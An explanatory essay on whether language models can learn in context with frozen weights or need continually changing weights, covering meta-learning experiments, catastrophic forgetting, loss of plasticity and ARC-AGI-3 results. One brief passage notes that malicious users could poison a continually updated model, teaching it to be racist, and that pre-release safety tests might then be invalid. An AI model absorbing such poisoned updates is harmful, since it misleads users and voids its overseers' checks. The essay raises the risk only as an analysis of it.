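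Younger and colleagues looked at what the trained networks stored in their memory loops. One network had learned to learn Boolean functions, which take two yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. It represented the sixteen such functions with a binary code across four units. It needed about ten examples to identify the right one, which is close to the best possible, since random examples take 8.3 steps on average to cover all four possible inputs. The network for quadratics instead stored continuous values, along with a signal that shrank as more examples arrived. Younger and colleagues think this signal gave early errors more influence, much as engineers often start training with a large step size and then reduce it.

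Whether the Boolean network counts as a learner is debatable, because its training had covered all sixteen functions and it only had to identify which one it was given. The quadratic network had to fit coefficients that it had not seen in training, but its functions still came from a family that training had prepared it for. Critics of the frozen-weight view rely mainly on this point.

In 2016, Duan and colleagues in *RL²* and Wang and colleagues in *Learning to reinforcement learn* applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Their recurrent networks received their own last action and the resulting reward as part of the input. The activations carried over from one attempt to the next within a task and reset when a new task began. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to raise the total reward across all attempts at a task. Training therefore favoured networks that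 explored when this led to more reward later and stopped when it no longer did.

Both teams tested their networks on bandit problems, which include the two-lever game. With its weights frozen, Duan's network did about as well on most of these problems as algorithms designed for them, but it fell behind those algorithms on the longest games with the most levers. Wang's team included pairs of levers whose chances of winning added up to 1, such as 0.9 and 0.1, so a loss on one lever was evidence that the other was better. Networks trained on such pairs used this link between the levers and beat standard algorithms, which treat each lever separately.

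Another of Wang's tests had eleven levers. One of the first ten gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1, while the eleventh gave a small reward whose size indicated which lever gave the 5. Although nobody had programmed it to do so, the trained network pulled the eleventh lever first, giving up some immediate reward for information, and then went straight to the best lever.

All these networks receive feedback while they perform, so they never have to retain what they learned without it. Klos and colleagues tested whether networks could do so. They trained the output weights of recurrent networks on a few signals from one family, such as waves with different periods, and then froze the weights. In most tasks, the network next spent 50 units of time imitating an unfamiliar signal with feedback, compared with 30,000 or 50,000 units of training. They then removed the feedback, and the network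 kept producing the new signal. This worked even for a chaotic system, where the aim was to produce the right kind of motion, since nothing can reproduce a chaotic path exactly for long.

Retention depended on an extra output that settled near a particular value for each task. The experimenters held this value constant once the teacher was removed, to keep the network from drifting into another behaviour. They compare this to freezing the weights after ordinary training. The networks also worked on signals between those used in training, and on signals slightly outside that range.

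These systems divide the work between weights and activations in a similar way. *Fast learning without synaptic plasticity in spiking neural networks* (Subramoney, Bellec and colleagues, 2024) reports the same division in networks whose units communicate by brief pulses, as neurons do. The weights came to store general information about the structure of the tasks, and the network's activity handled whatever was new.

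A trained learner also doesn't have to imitate gradient descent. In 2022, Goel, Kakade and colleagues presented an architecture that learns, in polynomial time, as well as any efficient learning algorithm that a constant-size program can describe. One of their test cases is parity, in which the learner must predict whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions of a string is odd or even. Neural networks usually struggle with this task, but Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, solves it quickly. The architecture learns parities as well as Gaussian elimination does. However, a polynomial-time method can still be far too slow to use.

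### Attention as a gradient step

Most of today's language models are transformers. They do not need a loop to retain information, because they keep activations for every earlier token in the context and use them through an operation called attention. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues showed how a single attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent on examples in its context.

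An attention layer uses its fixed weights to compute a key, a value and a query for each token. It then multiplies the current token's query by the key of each other token, and uses the result to decide how much of that token's value to add in. (In most transformers a further operation, the softmax, turns these results into proportions. Von Oswald's construction leaves it out, which makes the attention linear.)

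Suppose the context contains the example pair (2, 6), and the new input is 3. The layer's fixed weights contain a starting guess of w = 1. Let them also produce these three numbers:

- The key is the example's input, 2.
- The value is the error that the starting guess makes on the example, 6 − 1 × 2 = 4.
- The query is the new input, 3.

The layer multiplies the query by the key to get 6, and multiplies that by the value to get 24. A fixed factor of 0.1 reduces this to 2.4. Added to the starting guess's prediction of 1 × 3 = 3, it gives 5.4. Ordinary gradient descent would have raised the weight to 1.8 and then predicted 1.8 × 3, which is also 5.4. The two agree because they perform the same multiplications in a different order:

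(1 + 0.1 × 4 × 2) × 3 = 1 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 × (2 × 3)

With more examples, the layer sums one such term per example, just as gradient descent sums the slopes. The number 1.8 does not appear in the network.

The layer also updates the example, so the next layer receives the remaining error, 6 − 3.6 = 2.4. A second layer of the same kind adds 0.1 × 2.4 × 6 = 1.44 and brings the prediction to 6.84. This matches the second step of gradient descent, which gives 2.28 × 3 = 6.84. A network with more layers can take more steps.

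Von Oswald's team also trained small attention networks on problems of this kind, and the trained networks closely resembled the team's construction. This is good evidence that training can find such a solution, but fitting straight lines without a softmax is very different from what a large language model does with a page of instructions.

A looser equivalence holds for ordinary transformer blocks, in which attention passes its output to another layer of units. The context changes what attention passes on, and a suitable change to the next layer's weights would have the same effect on the output. If a weight of 3 receives an activation of 4 instead of 2, the result rises from 6 to 12, as if the weight had doubled. But any change in activations can be described this way, useful or not, so the equivalence can't show that a model is learning.

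Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* that a wide enough network with random, frozen weights can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, given the right biases. A bias is a number added to a unit's total, so it acts like an input that never changes. An unchanging prompt at the start of a model's context plays a similar part. In one experiment, they used a single set of random weights for seven image-recognition tasks and trained 32,000 new biases for each task. On most of the tasks, the network performed nearly as well as fully trained networks with about 25 million adjustable numbers. Gradient descent chose the biases from outside the network. The experiment therefore shows the range of behaviour available without changing weights, but leaves open whether a network could find the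 right settings for itself.

### Copying a learner's history

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, took a more direct approach by training a transformer to imitate the process of learning. They ran a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and recorded its whole history on each, from its poor first attempts onward. They then trained the transformer to predict each action in these records from everything that came before it.

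The actions improve over each record. To predict them well, the transformer has to infer from the earlier attempts how skilled the learner has become and produce slightly better behaviour. When it acts in a new task, its own attempts fill the context, and it continues the pattern of improvement while its weights stay frozen. A transformer trained only on expert play would have no improvement to imitate.

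The method worked on tasks with rare rewards, tasks built from combinations of goals and tasks where the transformer saw only images. The transformer also learned from less experience than the algorithm it had copied. A transformer can learn faster than the original algorithm if researchers keep only every tenth attempt in the training record. The improvement in the record is then ten times as steep, and the transformer learns to improve at that rate.

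Algorithm distillation, as Laskin and his co-authors call the method, requires a context long enough to hold several attempts. A shorter context wouldn't show any improvement between attempts, so the early demonstrations used tasks with short attempts. Someone must also run the original algorithm on many related tasks before the transformer can be trained. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) applies the method to recurrent networks, which compress the past into a state of fixed size. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that imitating a learner can replace actual learning over long periods.

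### Regularities in unfamiliar sequences

Language models were not trained on learning histories of this sort, yet they too pick up new patterns from their context. Psychologists study a similar ability in people with sequences that seem arbitrary but follow hidden regularities, and they have mostly assumed that this kind of learning changes the brain's connections. *Computation or Weight Adaptation*, a 2024 preprint, challenges that assumption. In its experiments, language models with frozen weights captured arbitrary structures, unlike those of natural language, in sequences of words. The preprint concludes that a sufficiently trained system can adapt to new tasks "solely through computation". This is only suggestive evidence about brains, because a language model's success shows that the task can be done without changing any connections, but people may still change theirs when they do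 it.

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park and colleagues placed familiar words on the points of a grid or ring and gave models a sequence of words made by moving at random from neighbour to neighbour. A word's neighbours were unrelated to its usual meaning. As the sequence grew longer, the models' activations rearranged to match the layout, with neighbouring words ending up close together. Good predictions alone would be weaker evidence that the models had learned the layout, because a model could predict the next word fairly well by recalling what had followed the same word earlier.

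*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the task, but had the model name a valid neighbour either immediately after the walk or after several tokens of instructions. Models often had trouble using the map they had formed, and with some combinations of model and layout, the map formed early and then deteriorated. In-context learning in language models is therefore real but less consistent than the constructions with levers and straight lines would suggest.

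### When training favours learning in context

If learning in context can replace weight change, it matters under what conditions training produces it. Ku and colleagues used their comparison with evolution to make a prediction about this. Water fleas grow a protective helmet when they detect chemicals from a predator, while genetically identical fleas in safe water do not. Evolution favours this flexibility when conditions keep changing and offer reliable cues. When conditions are stable, a fixed trait takes fewer resources.

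To test whether the same holds for transformers, they varied stability and the reliability of cues in two tasks. In one, the network saw ten points on a wave and had to predict another. They made the cues less reliable by adding noise to the points, and varied stability by letting the wave change completely, gradually or not at all from one training step to the next. The other task used images of 1,623 handwritten characters, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1. The network saw two labelled images, one showing the same character as the image it had to label. It could copy that label or rely on one it had memorised. In this task, they varied how often the labels in the prompt were wrong and how often the true labels changed.

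They then gave each trained network prompts that contradicted what its weights had stored, and calculated a preference score:

S = E(weights) / (E(context) + E(weights))

E(context) is the network's squared error measured against the answer the prompt implies, and E(weights) is its squared error measured against the stored answer. Suppose the prompt implies 0.8, the stored answer is 0.2 and the network predicts 0.7. The errors are 0.01 and 0.25, so S = 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96. A score near 1 means the prediction is based on the context, and a score near 0 means the context has little effect on it.

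The results of 819 training runs largely matched the biology. Networks relied on context when the task kept changing and the cues were reliable, and in the wave task they switched almost entirely to their weights as the task became stable. But in the character task with perfectly reliable labels, they kept copying from the prompt even though the true labels never changed. Transformers seem to need few extra resources to stay flexible, unlike water fleas.

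Networks first learned whichever strategy was easiest to learn. In the character task, they began by using the context, because copying a label is easier than memorising 1,623 of them. In a stable environment, they often switched to relying on their weights later. When the experimenters cut the number of characters to 100, which made memorising easier, the networks started by relying on their weights. In the wave task, storing one approximate curve is easier than working out a new one from ten points, so some networks began by relying on their weights and later switched to using the context.

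This is encouraging for the frozen-weight view. Pretraining text should favour learning in context, since documents differ enormously and the beginning of each one is a good guide to the rest. But training can weaken the ability if the material is so stable that the weights can store the answers. The experiments used four-layer networks on simple tasks, and Ku and colleagues leave to future work whether the principles hold in more complex settings.

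### Longer contexts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of relying on context. He set out the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, where he compared in-context learning to a person's learning on the job, but called it "a little weaker and a little short term". Training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and a context of a million tokens lets it absorb what would take a person days or weeks to read. Amodei thought the two together might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and expected them to provide at least a large part of it.

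Amodei's main example was programming. A new employee may need six months to get to know a company's code, whereas a model can read the code into its context and start work. He said that unfamiliarity with the code was not among the main complaints he saw about Anthropic's coding agent. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory. Patel's video editors spend months learning what the audience likes, and much of that isn't written down. Language models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, and Patel had no way to help them improve over time as an employee would. Amodei answered that a sufficiently capable agent could study the earlier interviews and the history of edits, read the audience's reactions and ask the staff questions.

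He argues in part that the context can grow. "There's nothing preventing longer contexts from working," he said, and he called the remaining work an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on longer contexts and then find enough memory to run them, since the model must store the keys and values of all earlier tokens for attention. In the terms of the fixed-weight theorem, a longer context gives a frozen network more room for the values it adapts.

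A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, or 20 million tokens at the same rate. Storing the keys and values for 20 million tokens would take 20 times as much memory as for a million, and standard attention, which compares every token with every earlier one, would make about 400 times as many comparisons. Engineers have ways to reduce both the memory and the number of comparisons, and not everything an employee reads is worth keeping.

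Patel also objected that context lengths had grown quickly up to 2023 and then roughly levelled off, and that users reported worse performance when contexts became very long. Amodei suggested that performance may drop because developers train a model on short contexts and then run it on long ones. That would make the problem fixable, but a model that can hold 20 million tokens must still make good use of them, and the models that formed a map of a grid often could not use the map. Russin and colleagues found another weakness. In their experiments, networks retained what they learned in context less well than what they learned in their weights, although what they learned in context was more flexible.

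Amodei claims that models can get most of the way without changing their weights, but he does not claim that weight change is useless. Anthropic is also working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

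## The view that weights must keep changing

Steven Byrnes thinks that long contexts alone could not produce Amodei's "country of geniuses". He imagines sealing a group of human geniuses off from the world for a hundred years. They would emerge with entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. Byrnes doubts that language models with frozen weights could do this, however long their contexts were. Future models might keep up if the seal lasted only a minute, because a few steps of learning will fit in the activations, but his argument is about learning that builds up over a long time.

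### Knowledge and information

Byrnes distinguishes information, which lets a system keep track of what is going on, from knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking about the world. Longer contexts and better notes help a model that loses track of information, but Byrnes thinks they do much less for one that needs to build new knowledge.

One of Byrnes's main examples of real continual learning is DeepMind's 2013 deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. One part of the program chooses the next action, and another permanently changes the weights so that later actions will be better. The network starts with random weights and has no expert play to copy, but it keeps improving the longer it runs, building on what it learned earlier. Byrnes puts the human brain in the same class. He argues that a 15-year-old could not use a set of notes to skip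 the twenty years it takes to become a 35-year-old expert, and that no context would turn GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, into GPT-5.

The GPT-2 comparison proves little about today's models, because GPT-2 was a poor learner in context. Another of Byrnes's thought experiments is a fairer test. Byrnes imagines putting a long textbook on a completely unfamiliar science into a strong model's context, and asks whether the model could understand, criticise and extend the field. Byrnes is confident that it could not, because a model uses concepts fluently only when training has already put nearly all of them into its weights. This prediction fits the models that formed a map of a grid from their context and then struggled to use it, although a map of a few words is much simpler than a science.

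Recent results in mathematics are harder to interpret. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) cites an AI system that solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. If its weights were frozen while it worked, then frozen models can solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. But Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can "find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Byrnes's prediction is about new fields, so this result doesn't contradict it, but the prediction now covers less of what people would call genius.

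### Whether a frozen network can imitate a learner

Byrnes also makes a more technical argument. Suppose developers train a transformer to predict each move a deep Q-network makes while learning the game Breakout over a million iterations. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by choosing the most likely next move. To keep imitating the Q-network, the transformer would have to reproduce in its activations what a million updates did to the Q-network's weights. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice.

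The argument depends on the transformer's hypothesis space, the set of functions that training can choose from. Byrnes agrees that an ideal imitator, able to consider every possible program, would succeed. The Q-network and its learning rule are a program, so with enough evidence the imitator would eventually identify them. But real training can only choose among the functions that a transformer computes with different weights. It will settle on the one closest to the Q-network, which may still be a poor match.

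Cotter and Conwell's fixed-weight theorem shows that a network can learn with frozen weights, since a suitable recurrent network can carry out another network's learning rule in its activations. A recurrent network can apply one update after another for as long as it runs. A transformer is more limited because information passes only upwards through its layers as it processes text. If each layer performs one gradient step, as in von Oswald's construction, a model with 100 layers can perform about 100 steps in a row, however long the text is.

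The transformer can get around this limit by feeding its results back in through its own output, but that output carries little information. A choice among Breakout's four actions carries at most two bits. Written reasoning can carry more, and Byrnes allows the imitator 10,000 tokens of it. But the Q-network had roughly 700,000 weights, so writing out a single update at one token per weight would take about 700,000 tokens, and a million updates would take about 700 billion.

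This arithmetic assumes that the imitator follows the Q-network update by update. A frozen learner only has to reach similar skill, and there may be a shorter method for doing so, as Gaussian elimination is for parity problems. The limits of a transformer therefore make it implausible that a frozen model could copy a long learning process exactly, but they do not rule out reaching similar skill through a different process.

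Byrnes replies that training would be very unlikely to find such a process. A search over learning algorithms has to run each candidate for a long time to see how well it learns, and at large scale even one run takes a lot of compute. The more ambitious searches so far have covered about 100 bits' worth of possibilities, far less than the code of a typical learning algorithm contains. The fixed-weight theorem doesn't answer this objection, because it proves only that good weights exist. The trained learners of Hochreiter, Duan and Laskin show that gradient descent sometimes finds them, but only for short tasks similar to those used in training. Byrnes thinks the results on algorithm distillation, Laskin's method, are weaker than they appear. Nobody has yet shown a frozen network building up a large body of new skills over millions of steps, or proved that it can't happen.

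Today's language models also go through reinforcement learning, so an argument about imitation does not fully cover them. Byrnes makes the broader claim that no kind of training can produce a system with frozen weights that matches a long-running learner. A language model that gathered its own training data and ran gradient descent on it would count as a continual learner by Byrnes's standard, though Byrnes also doubts that this would work well. Byrnes explicitly declines to conclude from the argument about frozen weights that language models can never lead to superintelligence.

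### A world too big to learn once

Richard Sutton rejects the idea of a training phase that ends. "All learning is continual," he says in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and he finds it odd that the field needs the word "continual". Sutton and Javed, his former student, have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. Sutton thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

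Their main argument is the "big world hypothesis". The world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent can only ever approximate it, and must keep adjusting its approximation.

Continuing to change the weights can help even when the world never changes, as a network with one weight shows. Suppose that in one half of the world the right answer is the input times 1, and in the other half it is the input times 3. The network sees only the input, which is always 2. The best frozen weight is 2, which makes every answer wrong by 2, for a loss of 2 per example (half the squared error). If the weight instead keeps learning with a step size of 0.1, then each time the network crosses into the other half, its losses fall towards zero as 8, 2.88, 1.04 and so on, and add up to about 12.5. If it stays in each half for 20 examples, the average loss is about 0.63, less than a third of the frozen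 network's. If it crossed after every five examples, the frozen weight would do slightly better, because the learning weight would still be adjusting for most of them.

But a network that kept the multiplier in a loop of activations could adapt equally well. The big world hypothesis supports continual adaptation, but it supports changing the weights only if the activations can't hold everything the network learns over its lifetime.

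### Workers who improve on the job

Dwarkesh Patel came to a similar view as an employer. He wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that he had spent perhaps more than a hundred hours on language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models about five out of ten at these jobs, which he considered impressive. His complaint, which he later put to Amodei, was that the models did not improve with practice as a human editor does.

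Patel compared the way people teach language models to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, they leave, and the teacher writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student learns to play, however good the notes become. The analogy is most convincing for skills that are hard to put into words. But even in programming, Patel's coding agent would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the reason for it was missing from the summary of their session.

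In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the gap between models and people was one of degree. He argued that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that models could do the same through reinforcement learning. Models judged their own work less reliably and learned less from each update, he said, but they were improving at both. Greenblatt also thought that fairly simple fine-tuning would solve Patel's podcasting problems, if a company offered it in a convenient form. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called the difficulty "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and thought that more context and better access to a user's records would largely solve it.

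Patel sharpened the case in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). AI companies were paying for large numbers of training environments that taught models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. Patel argued that if models would soon learn on the job, this training was pointless, and if they would not, general intelligence was not close. He described a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that a network could easily learn this. Patel argued that an employer cannot build a separate training programme for every small part of a job, and does not need to for a human employee.

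The dilemma leaves out a possibility, which is that training on prepared tasks might make a model competent enough to start learning at work. Patel took roughly this position the following year in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. That essay also supplies the premise that the big world hypothesis needs. Meta's Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, stores about 320 kilobytes of activations for each token in its context. Its weights take up 140 gigabytes and were trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 0.075 bits per token. Activations therefore use some 35 million times as much storage per token. Six months of full-time reading comes to 20 million tokens, and their activations would fill 6.4 terabytes, more than 45 times the space of the weights. Newer methods of attention can shrink this a great deal, but Patel thinks some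 of the compression is valuable in itself, since people who learn a job keep a few general lessons and lose most of the detail.

Learning in the weights by gradient descent takes far more data than learning in context. Patel roughly estimates that models in training need about a million times as much data as people do. The coding tool Cursor can update one of its models from use because it receives more than 400 million requests a day, all of which train the same prediction about which edits users will accept. A single employee's week of work provides far less data. Learning in context is fast but uses a lot of memory, while learning in the weights is compact but slow, and Patel wants a method that is both fast and compact. One candidate trains the model to predict, without the context, what it would have predicted with it.

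In November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier that year Patel would have said it was at least most of a decade away. The forecast changed because Patel now thinks AI will soon be able to do AI research, which will speed up the discovery of whatever is missing. Patel still thinks AI is missing the ability to learn on the job. GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor", says Patel (2026) in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One can therefore believe that general ability requires learning on the job and still expect AI to have that ability soon.

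### Catastrophic forgetting

Developers could make a model's weights change during use by leaving gradient descent running. One reason they don't is that new training can destroy old skills, because gradient descent calculates each update only from the error on the examples it receives.

A network with two weights is enough to show the damage. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 0. In task A, the inputs (1, 1) should give 4, and training raises both weights to 2. In task B, the inputs (1, 0) should give 5. Training on B raises the first weight to 5 but leaves the second at 2, because the second input is 0. The network's output for A is now 7 instead of 4.

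The network did not run out of room, since weights of 5 and −1 would solve both tasks. Training that alternated between A and B would approach those values, but training on B alone never touches the second weight. The harm from each step depends on how much the tasks overlap:

change in A's answer = step size × error on B × (x_A · x_B)

The error is the target minus the network's answer. The last factor multiplies the two tasks' inputs position by position and adds the products. For (1, 1) and (1, 0) it is 1. If B's inputs had been (1, −1), it would have been 0, and the network could have learned B without affecting A. In large networks, the effect on A depends instead on the overlap between the two tasks' gradients.

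Researchers noticed this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, more than 35 years ago in very small networks. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the magazine Transformer, describes how the brain seems to avoid it. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the cortex changes slowly. According to one influential theory, the cortex then learns the new memories gradually, mixed with other experience, and this mixing resembles alternating between A and B. Engineers imitate this by storing old examples and replaying them during new training, but the store grows with every task. Other methods limit changes to a weight more strongly the more an earlier task depended on it.

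Forgetting also makes it risky to let users change a model. Transformer points out that if every conversation updated the weights, malicious users could teach the model to be racist, and well-meaning users would probably erode its original training over time. The computer scientist Yejin Choi adds that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid.

### Loss of plasticity

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and it can happen in several ways. One involves a type of unit, used in many networks, that outputs its total if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. If training makes a unit's total negative for every input, the unit always outputs 0. A small change in its weights leaves the output at 0, so the slope is 0 and gradient descent stops changing the weights. The unit then contributes nothing unless changes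 elsewhere in the network make its total positive for some input.

Large weights can also slow learning. Many networks rescale their activations so that only the proportions between weights matter, and a change of a given size alters those proportions less when the weights are large. For example, adding 0.1 to the second weight turns the vector (1, 0) by almost 6 degrees but turns (10, 0) by only about half a degree.

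Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, published the landmark demonstration in *Nature* in 2024. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), describes the main experiment. They made thousands of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, a network had to learn to tell two kinds of object apart, starting with the weights left by the previous task. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. The tasks had not become harder, so the network had become worse at learning.

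Their remedy, continual backpropagation, runs ordinary gradient descent but keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to fresh random weights. In the experiments, this preserved the networks' ability to learn. Sequoia Capital reports that Sutton now calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the same ideas. That claim goes beyond the ImageNet result, which measured how well networks learned new tasks, not how well they remembered old ones.

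Language models are much larger than Dohare's networks and have a different design, so it was unclear whether they would lose plasticity in the same way. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight transformers with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting the tables that convert tokens to numbers. (Hernandez-Garcia had also worked on the *Nature* paper.) They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion of Chinese, and so on through eight languages, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its error fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the model.

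At first, reading other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model passed a turning point and began to learn it less well. The two smallest got worse straight after the first cycle, and the 83-million-weight model after the seventh. The turning points roughly followed a power law:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of weights, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks a model can read before its plasticity starts to decline. For 314 million weights, T is about 138 blocks, or 690 billion tokens. Doubling the number of weights multiplies T by about 1.8, so larger models decline later, but with diminishing returns. For a billion weights, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens. This is close to a 2025 finding by Springer and colleagues that billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than about 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

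At the turning point, a model is as good at learning Vietnamese as it will ever be, so learning does not stop there. The changes on either side are small. The largest model's score improved by a little more than 1.5% before the turning point. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues had to smooth their measurements to find the turning points, because the effect of the most recent language often hid them.

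The formula also suggests that a single pretraining run can stay below the limit. The largest K2-Horizon model uses about 24 billion weights per token, which puts its limit at roughly 25 trillion tokens, well above the 15.1 trillion in its pretraining. Counting all 379 billion of its weights would make the limit about ten times higher. Both estimates are rough because they lie far outside the range of the experiment. A model that learned from one person's job would take over 500,000 years to read 25 trillion tokens, but a model that learned from all its users could do so in about two months at Cursor's 400 million requests a day, assuming a thousand tokens per request.

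Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested whether abrupt switches between tasks caused the problem, as some researchers had suspected, by training their three models of up to 27 million weights on all eight languages mixed together. The models still lost plasticity. The largest took 475 billion tokens to fall back to its initial score, compared with 320 billion when the languages were switched, so switching seems to worsen the loss but not to be its only cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call loss of plasticity a fundamental property of neural network training, which is a strong conclusion given that the mixed-language test covered only such small models.

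They found no single cause for the loss of plasticity. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive, but in the 12-million-weight model, plasticity kept falling while the share of inactive units did not rise. Neither the size of the weights nor the behaviour of the attention layers consistently matched the decline. Without a known cause, it is hard to tell whether Dohare's remedy would work in a large language model.

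### Building new learning on old

Andrew Lampinen thinks that continual learning research spent too long on these two obstacles. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* he points out that language models already go through several very different stages of training. If each stage erased what the network had learned in the last one, or left it unable to learn, the procedure would fail.

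Scale is a large part of his explanation. In wider networks the gradients for different tasks are sparser and overlap less, which shrinks the last factor in the formula for forgetting. Pretrained networks forget less than networks that start from random weights, and this advantage grows with size. Forgetting can also be less complete than it looks, because networks that fail an old task often still hold the relevant information in their earlier layers, and retraining the output layer recovers much of the skill.

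The evidence on scale is mixed. Transformer mentions signs that larger language models may forget more. But Lampinen says that size helps preserve plasticity, and the experiment with eight languages found the same. He also credits standard techniques such as rescaling activations and weight decay, which keeps weights small. The eight-language models used both and their plasticity still declined, though only after a great deal of training for their size. Lampinen claims that scale and pretraining have reduced forgetting and loss of plasticity without eliminating either, and the results so far support him.

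Lampinen thinks a bigger gap is that learning one thing does too little to help language models learn the next. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts will learn another one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they often learn an unfamiliar field less efficiently than one would expect after so much training. They may learn a new task well in context, but there is no general method for carrying what they learned beyond that context. A network could have this weakness even if it kept all its old skills and plasticity.

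This is close to what Byrnes means when he describes learning as a tower that keeps growing, but he thinks that what a model learns has to be stored in its weights. Lampinen thinks it may be enough for a model to write notes, retrieve them when useful and train on them later. In that case, the main difficulty is the cost of updating weights often, and perhaps separately for each user, which should fall as smaller models become more capable. Lampinen also considers it a real possibility that this won't be enough, and that a system will need kinds of memory that work together over every timescale, from the current sentence to its whole past.

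## Tests of learning with frozen and with changing weights

Amodei and Byrnes disagree about whether a model with fixed weights can master what its training did not contain. Lampinen suggests that written notes might be enough, which raises the question of whether changing the weights adds anything that context and notes cannot. Experiments in 2026 produced striking results from models whose weights were probably frozen. That year's comparisons of weight updates with context were smaller and less conclusive.

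### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and plan a way to reach it. The games require no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and space, and people can solve all of them. In one game, clicking in certain places lengthens, shortens or rotates coloured mechanisms.

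Language models could barely play ARC-AGI-3 at first. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by the blogger ddxgz, reports that in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July, GPT-6 at 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97%.

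A model's score on a game can depend heavily on what it retains between turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of running the same model. In the standard one, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses it when it grows too long. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with notes alone and 98.6% with its reasoning preserved. At low effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Neither arrangement changes the weights, so the gap comes from what the model retains outside them. A poor result with notes is therefore weak evidence that a frozen model can't learn. It does support Patel's complaint that notes lose much of what a learner has worked out, even though Astra's notes were good enough to include an algebraic shorthand it devised for the state of a game.

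Astra also learned from little experience. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. On Chollet's definition of intelligence, this efficiency matters more than the score.

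The rules of each game were new to the model, so it must have found them by experiment, as the networks trained by Duan and Wang did with unfamiliar levers. But the designers built the rules from familiar parts. A maze with guards and moving patrols, for example, requires a new combination of old ideas more than a new idea. Some of the games are also public, and for a model trained on those or on imitations, the other games would be new examples of a familiar kind. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

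The games are also short. Human players attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes. These results show that a frozen model can adapt to some unfamiliar tasks, but such short games hardly test Byrnes's argument, which is about learning that builds up over years.

### Mathematics from single prompts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model attempted. Almost all came from one agent working from one prompt, according to OpenAI's statement in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

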